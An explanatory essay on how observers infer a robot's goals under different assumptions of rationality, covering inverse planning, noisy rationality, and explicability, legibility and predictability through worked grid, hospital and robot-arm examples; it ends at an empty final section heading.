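# Inferring an agent's goals when it can no longer be assumed rational

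## What an observer infers from behaviour, and where rationality comes in

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Psychologists study it as part of how people understand one another. Researchers in robotics and in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, build it into machines that work around people. Nearly all of them assume that the agent is more or less rational, but only in the sense that it pursues its goals reasonably efficiently.

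Suppose a nurse watches a hospital delivery robot leave the reception desk. As far as she knows, it serves two places, the pharmacy and the laboratory. Each is 20 metres away along a central corridor that forks near its far end. The robot turns into a service passage instead. The passage comes out beside the pharmacy after 24 metres, and the laboratory is 30 metres away by this route. The nurse cannot think why the robot would go that way, but she is fairly sure it is going to the pharmacy.

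In planning, a goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the agent's starting point to the goal. Each action has a cost (here, metres travelled), and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. The prefix is the part of the behaviour that the nurse has seen so far, and a completion is any way it could continue to a goal. The extra cost of a behaviour is its cost minus that of an optimal plan for the same goal. The passage has an extra cost of 4 metres if the goal is the pharmacy and 10 metres if it is the laboratory.

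*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how agents can make their behaviour easier or harder to interpret, distinguishes two models of the agent. The agent model covers the robot's actual abilities, situation, goal and way of computing plans. The observer model covers what the nurse believes about these things. The two can differ. If a cleaning crew has closed the corridor and only the robot knows, the passage is its best route, and taking it looks odd only because the observer model leaves out the closure.

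### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts from what the agent did and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The observer computes the product on the right for every goal she is considering, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior, the probability she gave the goal before the agent moved. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would behave the way she saw.

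To work out the likelihood of a robot's route given its goal, the observer needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how the agent's choices depend on its goals, beliefs and costs. A floor plan and a list of destinations determine which routes lead to the pharmacy and how long each one is, but not how often a robot bound for the pharmacy would take the longer route. Baker and colleagues take their rationality model from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose principle of rationality is the expectation that agents will tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs about the world. Without some principle of this kind, the problem has too many solutions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already pointed out in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that many combinations of beliefs and desires usually fit any given stretch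 of behaviour.

### Any plan, the best plan, or a fairly good one

The least demanding rationality model assumes only that the agent is following some valid plan for its goal, however wasteful. An observer using this model rules out a goal only when no continuation of the agent's actions could reach it. Chakraborti and colleagues found that some research on agents that hide their goals assumes this type of observer. Under this model, the nurse would learn nothing from the robot's detour, because the robot can still reach both rooms.

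A much stricter model admits only optimal plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) keep a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions, on the grounds that a perfectly rational agent would follow such a plan. They test this by checking whether the best plan that includes the observed actions is as good as the best plan overall for that goal. In one of their examples, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. After three observed moves, "tray" is the only word the agent can still complete in 14 in total, so they rule out the other two.

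This works well until the agent makes a mistake. The hospital robot has taken a route that is optimal for neither room, so the strict observer would conclude that it is going to neither. Ramírez and Geffner also acknowledge that their method rules out goals but does not weigh the ones that remain.

A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, relaxed the assumption. They illustrate the need for it with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six marked cells and gets there by a path that is not the shortest. No goal has an optimal plan that matches the path, and their earlier method would have rejected all six. The replacement is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost:

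P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of plan)

The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) explain that the agent takes only optimal plans as β goes to infinity and chooses at random when β = 0. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea one action at a time, so the observer can update after every step. In their model, each action's probability rises exponentially with β times its expected value.

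Ramírez and Geffner avoid adding up the probabilities of all possible plans. For each goal, they use an ordinary planning program to find the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. If the first cost exceeds the second by Δ, the odds that an agent with that goal would produce the observations are exp(−βΔ) to 1. On the grid, after six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for the cell marked A and 0.8 for the cell marked C, so C comes out as the likelier destination. By step 11, the true goal, E, is the only likely candidate. This shortcut can give the wrong odds because it treats the lowest-cost plan as if it were the only one. When four plans have the same cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives even odds, although the odds should be three to one against.

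If the robot does not turn back, the hospital has one route of each kind to each room, so the formula is exact. Δ is 4 for the pharmacy and 10 for the laboratory. If the nurse initially thinks the two rooms are equally likely destinations, her conclusions depend on β as follows.

| β (per metre) | Chance of the passage if bound for the pharmacy | Chance of the passage if bound for the laboratory | Resulting probability of the pharmacy |
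|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.005% | 99.7% |

In the bottom row the nurse is almost certain that the robot is going to the pharmacy, although she would have expected a pharmacy-bound robot to take the passage less than one time in fifty. A strange detour can still reveal the robot's destination because Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other. Once she has rescaled the results to add up to 1, her answer doesn't show how badly all the goals fitted the robot's behaviour.

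Noisy rationality is still commonly used. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores each goal by how close the observed actions come to a least-cost plan, and suggests using a Boltzmann distribution to turn the scores into probabilities. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes the whole cost-based approach as "grounded in the assumption of agent rationality".

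### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as a theory of human judgement in three experiments with animated mazes. Sixteen volunteers watched a small circle, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a grid with a wall and three lettered goals. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. Another 16 judged in hindsight which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on its path, and 23 predicted its route from a new starting place.

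The volunteers took into account what the alien could have done but didn't. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked round the wall anyway, they judged the goal that the gap led to less likely, as if reasoning that an alien heading for that goal would have used the shortcut. When the wall was solid, they did not count the same path against that goal.

The researchers compared these ratings with several versions of inverse planning. One gave the alien a single fixed goal, so any detour had to count as noise. Another let the goal change along the way, and another let the alien visit a subgoal first. The changing-goal version matched people best in the live ratings (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.82 for the fixed goal) and in the hindsight ratings (0.95 against 0.57). The subgoal version was best at predicting new routes, with a correlation of 0.96. These figures should be interpreted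 carefully, because a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96 in the live ratings. In most of the mazes, that rule could not be distinguished from real planning. The two differed mainly in trials where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not.

In the live ratings, the best-fitting β was 0.5 for the fixed-goal version and 2.0 for the changing-goal version. How irrational an agent looks therefore depends partly on which goals the observer is willing to attribute to it. The nurse could still see her robot as rational if she supposed that it had something to drop off in the passage. Baker and colleagues warn that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and that a long enough chain of subgoals can fit any path exactly. Their model limits such explanations only by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability.

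The volunteers, however, were told from the start that the aliens were intelligent. The experiments measure how people infer goals from an agent they already consider purposeful. They provide little evidence about when people stop considering an agent purposeful, or what they do next.

### What suspending rationality can mean

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three properties of behaviour. Behaviour is explicable if it matches what the observer expects of the agent. It is legible if it reveals which of several possible goals the agent has. It is predictable if the observer can anticipate how it will continue. The robot's turn into the passage is legible but inexplicable. It is also predictable, because the passage has no side doors.

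According to the survey, explicability presupposes that the agent is rational, while legibility and predictability do not. This seems to conflict with the top row of the table, where an observer learns nothing from a random robot's detour. An observer who sees behaviour that makes no sense but reveals the agent's goal may also stop believing that the agent is rational, and the survey notes that it is then "unclear how the observer may be modeled".

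The answer depends on what she has stopped believing. She may decide only that the agent is noisier than she thought. The noisy-rationality model can handle this with a lower β, but lowering β also makes her less confident about the goal. Suppose the nurse initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be careful (β = 1) or careless (β = 0.1). After seeing the detour, she is 97 per cent sure that it is careless and 61 per cent sure that its goal is the pharmacy. If she had been certain that it was careful, she would have been 99.7 per cent sure of the pharmacy.

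The agent may instead err systematically. Perhaps the robot's map is missing the central corridor, or it plans only a few metres ahead. Lowering β is the wrong fix, because a noisy agent's errors are scattered and this robot will take the same passage every day. An observer could easily mistake that passage for a subgoal. In the maze experiments, people grew more confident of a subgoal each time the alien passed through the same out-of-the-way spot, and a robot with a faulty map would produce the same kind of evidence. To recover the robot's goal, the nurse needs a rationality model that includes the fault. Under that model, the detour may be what she should expect of a robot going to the pharmacy.

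The most radical doubt is about the observer's whole model. The robot may be heading for a third room that the nurse has never heard of, or it may have broken down and be heading nowhere. Neither changing β nor modelling the robot's mistakes better would cover this, because the truth is not among the hypotheses she is comparing. She will still get a confident answer from Bayes' rule, because the probabilities of the goals on her list have to add up to 1. Sreedharan and colleagues add the hypothesis that none of her explicit models of the agent is right. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) observes that earlier research on legibility had in effect given that hypothesis a probability of zero.

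## A grid-world robot: which judgements need a rational agent

Chakraborti and colleagues make their claim about rationality in a single sentence, in a list of open problems near the end of their survey, and give no argument for it. But their definitions of explicability, legibility and predictability provide most of what an argument would need, and a robot on a small grid is enough to test the claim.

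They use such a robot to explain the three terms. It can move across the squares of a grid but cannot go backwards. In the first picture, the robot has three possible goals. One route is legible because its first move reveals the goal. Another leaves all three goals likely in its early stages. In the second picture, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight to it. The robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall, so a roundabout route may be better. That route is inexplicable because it is longer than necessary in the observer model. In the third picture, several routes to a known goal are equally short, so all of them are explicable. Only one is predictable, because after its first move there is only one way to continue.

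### What the observer counts

All three definitions depend on the completions of a prefix. The observer has seen the robot do something, and she considers the ways in which it could carry on. She accepts some of these completions as plans for a particular goal and rejects others. Let A(g) be the set of completions that she accepts for a goal g, and let G be the goal that she takes the robot to have. In simplified form, the definitions are:

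- Explicable: A(G) contains at least one completion.
- Predictable: A(G) contains at least one completion, and as few as possible.
- Legible: as few goals as possible have a completion that she accepts.

In each case the plan must also achieve the robot's actual goal in the agent model. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a stricter version of explicability for a pessimistic observer, who wants every possible completion to be acceptable. They also treat all three properties as matters of degree. If the robot does not know the observer model, for example, it can only try to get close to a plan that the observer would accept.

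What the observer accepts depends on what Chakraborti and colleagues call her computational model, which can be sound, satisficing, optimal or complete. These terms come from planning software. A sound planner produces only plans that reach the goal, and a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. An optimal planner finds the best plan, and a satisficing planner finds one that is good enough. Chakraborti and colleagues say little about what the terms mean for an observer, but they specify that an "optimal" observer accepts only optimal plans, and that a "complete" observer accepts a goal whenever some plan for it fits what she has seen. They use "satisficing" for an observer who assumes noisy rationality, and they don't apply "sound" to any of the research they survey.

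The computational model is meant to describe how well the observer can plan. Chakraborti and colleagues note that almost all the research they cover assumes a perfectly rational observer, and they suggest alternatives such as modelling people who think only a few steps ahead. But the observer decides what to accept by planning in the robot's place, so the model also determines how rational she takes the robot to be.

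*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) is one exception. Its observer cannot see the robot's actions directly. She receives signals from sensors and keeps a list of every state of the world that could have produced them. She does not consider the cost of the robot's actions. A plan is "j-legible" if at most j of the candidate goals are still possible at the end. In one example, a robot assembles either chairs or tables while a sensor reports what type of part it is holding. Both products have legs, so a robot that is meant to show it is making a chair should start with the seat or the back.

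### A robot that cannot go back

A robot moves on a grid with three rows and three columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time, up, left or right. It can never move down or return to a square it has visited. There is a lift in the top right corner and a charger in the bottom right corner. Nine routes lead from the start to the lift. Six take four moves, the minimum, two take six moves, and one takes eight moves and visits all nine squares.

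Two observers watch the robot. The strict one accepts only the shortest routes to a goal, while the lenient one accepts any route that gets there and so assumes nothing about efficiency.

Suppose neither observer knows the goal, and the robot first moves up. It cannot come back down, so it can no longer reach the charger, and the lenient observer concludes that it is going to the lift. The move is perfectly legible to her. If the robot had moved right instead, both goals would still have been possible.

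Now suppose both observers know the robot is going to the lift and want to predict its route. The table shows how many completions each would accept.

| What the robot has done so far | Lenient observer | Strict observer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 |
| Right | 6 | 3 |
| Up | 3 | 3 |
| Up, up | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, up, left, left | 1 | 0 |

After two moves up, the robot can only go along the top row, and the lenient observer can predict the rest of its route with certainty. She can do the same in the last case in the table, where the robot has gone along the bottom of the grid and back along the middle, because there is only one way left to reach the lift. No efficient robot would take this route, so the strict observer finds no acceptable completion. For the first move, the lenient observer finds a robot that goes up more predictable than one that goes right, while the strict observer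 finds them equally predictable.

Explicability fares much worse. The lenient observer accepts all nine routes to the lift, so the eight-move route is as explicable to her as a four-move one. Only a robot that fails could surprise her, for example by going up, right, up and then left, which would leave it stuck in the top left corner. Explicability could therefore no longer distinguish between successful plans, which is its main purpose.

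So far the claim holds up. Legibility and predictability still apply when the observer stops assuming efficiency, and explicability loses nearly all its content. But the argument depends heavily on the rule that the robot cannot go back. If it could retrace its steps, no first move would put the charger out of reach, and no sequence of moves would determine its route to the lift. A lenient observer would learn nothing about the goal or the route until the robot arrived. The hospital nurse would be in the same position if she accepted any valid plan.

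A prompt in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a robot that must carry a block to a place five steps away, by a path on the left or one on the right. The robot picks up the block and takes one step to the left. The language model has to judge whether this partial plan is predictable, and one of the reasons it can choose is that the robot will take the left path. This answer is correct only if the robot doesn't turn back, which is easy to assume without noticing. Nothing in the description prevents the robot from turning back, and the most obvious reason to think it won't is that doing so would waste steps.

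The chair example has the same weakness. A robot could pick up a seat, put it down and build a table. The formal measure that Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati use avoids this problem because their observer waits until the robot has finished, then counts the goals it could have achieved. This kind of legibility does not require assuming that the robot is efficient, even when it can undo its actions. But it is less useful, because an observer usually wants to know the goal while there is still time to respond. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the final state often makes the goal obvious anyway.

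### The usual formulas do assume efficiency

One objection to the claim is that most researchers measure legibility and predictability using probabilities that depend on cost, rather than by counting. For instance, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. It calls this ratio a degree of rationality, and the observer favours goals with a high ratio.

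Suppose there is a third possible goal, a door in the top left corner of the grid. The shortest route to it is two moves up, and any route that starts by going right takes at least four. If the robot's first move is to the right, the door therefore gets a ratio of 0.5. The lift and the charger both get 1, because going right is a good start towards either. The lenient observer, by contrast, would keep all three goals on her list and learn nothing from the move.

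An observer who assumes noisy rationality can reach finer conclusions. If she initially considers the three goals equally likely, her beliefs after one move depend on the rationality parameter β.

| First move | β | Charger | Lift | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Right | 0 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Up | 1 | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Up | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When β is 0, the robot picks at random among the routes that reach its goal. Its behaviour still carries some information, because different routes lead to different goals. The only route to the charger starts by going right, but only six of the nine routes to the lift do, and six of the nine to the door. In the hospital, a random robot's behaviour carried no information because each room had one route of each kind. A move up rules out the charger whatever the value of β, so the lenient observer's conclusion about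 the charger still holds in the probabilistic version. Everything else in the table depends on how efficient the observer thinks the robot is, or on how many routes there are.

Predictability works in much the same way. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal will correctly infer the rest of the plan from its first t actions. They assume noisy rationality, which gives:

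P(rest | first t actions) = exp(−β × cost of the rest) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over every possible way to finish

If there is only one completion, its probability is 1 for any β. If β is 0, each completion's probability is 1 divided by the number of completions, so minimising that number, as in the survey's definition, maximises t-predictability for a robot that ignores cost. When there are several completions and β is above 0, more efficient completions are more probable. After the grid robot moves right, each of the three shortest routes to the lift has a probability of 1 in 6 when β is 0, and this rises towards 1 in 3 as β increases.

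Fisac and colleagues also tested how well people make such predictions. They analysed data from 200 online participants, who watched a robot that had to visit five or six targets in any order. Each group saw the robot visit none, one or two of the targets, then predicted the order of the rest. One of the three robots tested always took the shortest route overall. The second chose its first target, and the third its first two, to make the remaining order as clear as possible, even if this meant a longer journey.

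A lenient observer would have found the three robots equally hard to predict, because any order was allowed. After seeing any of them visit two of the five targets, she would have had to choose between six possible orders for the other three. But the participants predicted some robots much more accurately than others. Those who saw two targets made more accurate predictions for the robot that had planned for two than for the robot that took the shortest route. Across the experiment, the correlation between the formula's predictions and people's accuracy was 0.87. People evidently expected the robots to keep their journeys short, although the experiment may have encouraged this by having participants first practise finding the quickest route themselves.

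The same experiment provides evidence that a plan can be predictable without being explicable. Fisac and colleagues write that, in one layout, the first move of the robot that planned for two observed targets "seems irrational", but after the second move the rest of the route is as clear as it can be. Participants who saw two targets said that this robot was easy to predict, but some also complained about its "weird starting points". They liked the shortest-route robot least, and their choices and rankings favoured the robots that planned for one target and for two about equally. In a later study with physical robots, 12 of 14 people preferred a robot that planned for one observed target to one that took the shortest route.

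These participants may still have thought of the robot as rational. In the formula, the cost of the first t actions cancels out, so a strange beginning doesn't affect what the observer expects next. She assumes that the robot will be reasonably efficient from now on, however badly it began. An observer who lowered β because of the strange beginning would make less confident predictions, except where only one completion was left.

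### Predictability as explicability plus something else

The survey's definitions also seem to contradict the claim. Chakraborti and colleagues define predictability as the conditions for explicability plus a requirement that there be as few acceptable completions as possible. If explicability needs a rational agent, predictability should need one too. But they also write that a predictable plan can be inexplicable, citing the plans of Fisac and colleagues as an example.

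They explain this by distinguishing between judgements made at different times. In their account, explicability concerns the entire plan, while predictability concerns the part still to come. Before the robot moves, the observer can only predict a plan she would expect, so a predictable plan has to be explicable. Once the robot has started, she may be able to tell exactly what it will do next even if she would not have expected the plan as a whole.

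This only partly resolves the conflict. After the robot has gone along the bottom of the grid and back along the middle, the strict observer accepts no completion. The plan therefore fails the condition for explicability and cannot count as predictable, even though she can see that there is only one way to the lift. To predict the rest, she has to treat the robot's current square as a new starting point. The remaining three moves are the shortest route from there, so she can accept them. The formula of Fisac and colleagues already treats the current square this way, because past costs cancel out, but the definitions in the survey don't mention it.

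The lenient observer doesn't have this problem. For her, the explicability condition requires only that at least one completion reaches the goal, which is true of any plan that will succeed. Its only effect is to prevent a prefix with no completions from counting as the most predictable.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a later book from the same research group, leaves the condition out. Its predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of completions that reach the goal, whatever they cost. The legibility score depends on how many of the observer's possible models of the robot fit a plan that reaches its goal, and need not refer to cost either. Only the explicability score compares the robot's plan with the plans a person expects. These definitions fit the claim better than those in the original survey. Sreedharan and colleagues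 had meanwhile recast all three measures in Bayesian terms, with the older definitions as special cases.

### Expectations that people learn

The lenient observer shows that explicability needs a standard that some successful plans fail to meet, but not that this standard has to be efficiency. People may expect a robot to follow rules, or to do what it did yesterday.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, tried to learn people's expectations from examples instead of assuming them in advance. They proposed that people make sense of a robot's plan by assigning each action to a task, such as collecting or storing something. A plan's explicability is the proportion of its actions that people can assign to a task. They trained a statistical model on plans that people had labelled in this way, so that the robot could estimate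 how people would label a new plan and take this into account when planning.

The researchers tested the method with a robot that built towers out of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. For each of eight towers, 13 people watched videos of the plan that took the robot the least effort and of a plan produced by the method. The viewers could assign 97.3 per cent of the actions to a task in the method's plans, compared with 77.8 per cent in the least-effort plans. They also rated the method's plans easier to understand, with an average score of 9.65 out of 10 against 6.92.

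The people who labelled the plans may have assumed that the robot was rational, although the method doesn't. In one test, the robot's optimal plan included extra moves to avoid lifting a heavy block, while the more explicable plan was more direct. Someone who expected the shortest plan and didn't know about the weights would have made the same judgement. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program labelled a rover's actions, and they built the assumption of rationality into that program. It marked an action as inexplicable whenever the action failed to shorten the rest of the plan.

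Chakraborti and colleagues raise a different problem with this approach. Someone can understand the purpose of an action without having expected it. An observer could label every move of the eight-move route as "going to the lift" and still be surprised by the route. They also warn that people asked what they expect of a robot may instead report what they would prefer.

A study of self-driving cars offers a clearer example of a standard other than efficiency. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, questioned 20 licensed drivers, all of whom said that a car should signal before it changes lanes. A simulated car's plan was inexplicable when the car signalled after changing lanes, and moving the signal first was enough to make it explicable. The researchers then compared the car's lowest-cost plans with plans chosen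 for their explicability in 13 new situations. Ten people judged the actions and gave the explicable plans higher scores in every situation. In six of the 13, the two plans had the same cost, so cost alone could not have determined which one the car should choose.

Rationality is still part of the definition here, because for Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues the expected plans are the ones with the lowest cost in the person's model of the car. They put the drivers' rules into this model by changing the costs of actions and the conditions under which the car can take them. In a second experiment, with a delivery robot, they assigned a high cost to carrying a drink on the same tray as an electronic device, because people would worry about spills.

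A modeller can turn almost any rule into a penalty in this way, and an agent that follows the rule then counts as rational by definition. This is similar to explaining a detour by giving the agent an extra goal. The assumption of rationality adds little to such a model, since the drivers' rules determine what the observer expects.

Familiarity can have the same effect. If the grid robot takes the eight-move route to the lift every morning, regular observers will come to expect this, and a four-move trip would surprise them. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that robots will have less need to behave explicably as people get used to their quirks. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) similarly treats explicability as relative to whatever model the observer uses to explain the agent.

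### The claim in a form that holds

Explicability requires a standard of expected behaviour that some successful plans fail to meet. Efficiency is the most common standard but not the only one, so the agent does not strictly have to be rational. Legibility and predictability don't need such a standard if the agent's actions rule out some of its possible goals or some of the ways to reach them. But when the agent can easily undo its actions, an observer who wants to infer its goal or plan before it finishes will usually have to assume something about its efficiency, its habits or the rules it follows.

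The lenient observer still assumes that the robot has one of the goals on her list and will reach it. Suppose instead that it has no goal and picks each move at random from those available until it reaches the lift or gets stuck. If its first move is up, it will reach the lift seven times out of eight. An observer who predicts this outcome will usually be right, but she will be wrong if she concludes that the lift was its goal. An agent's behaviour can therefore be predictable to an observer who doesn't believe it has a goal, but it can't be legible to her.

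## A robot arm that exaggerates its reach

The grid robot could reveal its goal by making the other goals unreachable. An arm reaching across a table can't do this, because it could turn towards a different object at any point. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore measures how well an arm's movement reveals its goal by assuming that the observer expects the arm to be efficient. This measure works well for small exaggerations, but a robot that tries to maximize its score will eventually move in ways that confuse observers.

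### From motion to goal and from goal to motion

Dragan and colleagues start from the work of the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely on how people interpret actions. Someone who sees a person pouring beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, and someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects to see beans go into the grinder. Dragan and colleagues link legibility to the inference from action to goal, and predictability to the inference from goal to action.

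Their version of legibility also requires the observer to infer the goal quickly and confidently. Their version of predictability covers the entire movement, not just the remaining part, so it is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicability. It corresponds to the measure Fisac and colleagues use when the observer has not yet seen any of the plan.

Both properties depend on a cost function C, the quantity the observer thinks the arm is trying to minimise. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use half the squared speed, summed over the movement. A straight reach at constant speed minimises this cost. Their predictability score is exp(−C), so it falls exponentially as the cost rises.

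To infer the goal, the observer considers how efficient each possible goal would make the movement so far. Let S be the hand's starting point and Q its current position, and let V(Q, G) be the cost of the cheapest way to get from Q to goal G. Then:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

The top of the fraction describes the best movement to G that begins with the observed path, and the bottom describes the best movement to G from the start. This is noisy rationality with β set to 1, so a goal becomes less probable as the extra cost of the path to it rises. Like Ramírez and Geffner, Dragan and Srinivasa use the lowest-cost path to stand in for all possible paths. With this cost function, the shortcut affects every goal equally, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

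The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the actual goal, G*, over the course of the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total time, so that early moments count for more. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this score, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) reuses the formulation of legibility and the observer model.

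### Why the arm bends away

Suppose a cup and a bottle stand 20 centimetres apart, with the cup on the left. The robot's hand starts some distance back, midway between them, and reaches for the bottle. If it moves in a straight line, the first part of the movement is also a fairly good start towards the cup, so the observer can't yet be sure of the goal.

With the squared-speed cost, the minimum cost of covering a distance in a given time is proportional to the square of the distance. The odds of bottle against cup therefore depend on the difference between the hand's squared distances from the two objects. When the hand is x centimetres to the right of the midline, this difference is (x + 10)² − (x − 10)², or 40x. How far forward the hand has moved does not affect it, because forward movement adds the same amount to both squared distances.

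The logarithm of the odds is therefore proportional to x. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the bottle halfway through a direct reach, when x is 5 centimetres. If the hand had swung out to 15 centimetres, the odds would be 3³, or 27 to 1. At 50 centimetres, with the hand far beyond the bottle, they would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa wrote a program that starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly makes small changes to raise its legibility score. These changes exaggerated the robot's movements away from the wrong object, and did so more when the two objects were closer together. Nobody had programmed in this exaggeration, which is one of the classic principles of animation.

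They also found that the score put no limit on how much the program exaggerated. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, they proved that moving the path further in the direction from the wrong object to the right one always improves the score. The improvements get smaller as the observer approaches certainty, but never reach zero.

The odds keep growing partly because of the choice of cost function. If the observer judged efficiency by path length, the difference between the hand's distances from the two objects could never exceed 20 centimetres, so the odds would stop growing. The formula also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the cost function.

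### How a bad fit cancels out

The term C(path so far) appears in the calculation for every goal, and its value is always the same. It therefore cancels when the observer rescales the probabilities, which leaves:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

This depends only on where the hand started and where it is now. If the hand had scribbled in the air on its way to Q, the observer would have the same beliefs about its goal when it got there.

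In a simple numerical example, an office robot is fetching either coffee or the mail, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. The robot takes a detour that is 14 units worse than the best route if it is fetching coffee and 20 units worse if it is fetching the mail. With β = 1, the robot is e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million) times less likely to take the detour than the best route if its goal is coffee, and e²⁰ (about 485 million) times less likely if its goal is the mail.

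To turn these figures into likelihoods, the observer divides each by a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all the routes for that goal add up to 1. If the constant is the same for both goals, it cancels too:

P(coffee | detour) = e⁻¹⁴ / (e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻²⁰) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 99.8%

The odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1, in favour of coffee. Only the difference of 6 between the two extra costs affects the answer, as the following table shows.

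| Extra cost if coffee | Extra cost if mail | Probability relative to the best coffee route | Resulting probability of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 14 | 20 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.8% |
| 100 | 106 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.8% |

The observer's hypothesis set is closed, meaning that she, like the nurse, considers only the goals on her list. She is therefore as confident after an absurd route as after a perfect one. Her confidence in both goals could fall only if the set were open, as it would be with the extra hypothesis of Sreedharan and colleagues.

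Someone watching an ordinary robot may never see a route strange enough for this to matter. But Dragan and Srinivasa's program searches for paths with high scores, and the score includes no penalty for strangeness.

### Testing the two properties on people

Dragan and colleagues had first tested whether legibility and predictability can conflict in practice. They made pairs of videos in which a character reached for one of two objects close together, directly in one video and with an exaggerated motion in the other. The character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person. They cropped out the person's head so viewers couldn't follow the person's gaze. According to the formulas, HERB's direct reach was more predictable than its exaggerated one (0.54 against 0.42) but less legible (0.63 against 0.67).

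The researchers recruited 432 people online and divided them between two tasks. In the predictability task, participants knew the goal and drew the path they expected before watching videos of both reaches. They then rated how well each reach matched their expectations from 1 to 7, and rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on average. In the legibility task, participants watched one video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier participants gave them. The average score was 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each task.

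The predictability result did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the direct one. (The researchers report that it did hold for the person, but the printed p-value of 0.28 would not be significant and may be a misprint.) They asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to approach from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time because it wasn't flexible enough to reach straight for the goal. A third thought it would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

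All five gave reasons for their answers. They seem to have assumed that HERB would act sensibly, but disagreed about what would be sensible for a robot with its body. So if the formula uses the wrong cost function, it can assign a high cost to a movement that doesn't seem irrational to the observer.

Moderate exaggeration also appears to help people work with robots. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, describes a study in which 18 people prepared tea orders with HERB by working out which cup it was reaching for and collecting the matching ingredients. The results suggested that legible motion made the collaboration more effective and fluent than predictable motion did, although this improvement was smaller than the one predictable motion made over motion that ignored the observer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where people and a robot shared control of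 a task, legible motion reduced users' effort by 27 per cent but increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

These benefits may depend on how many objects the robot could be reaching for. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, point out that the 2013 experiment used videos with only two objects. They tested two other ways of planning legible reaches on real robots, with 40 participants. The methods worked about equally well with five objects in a row, but one was significantly better on a table cluttered with 20.

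### How much exaggeration is too much

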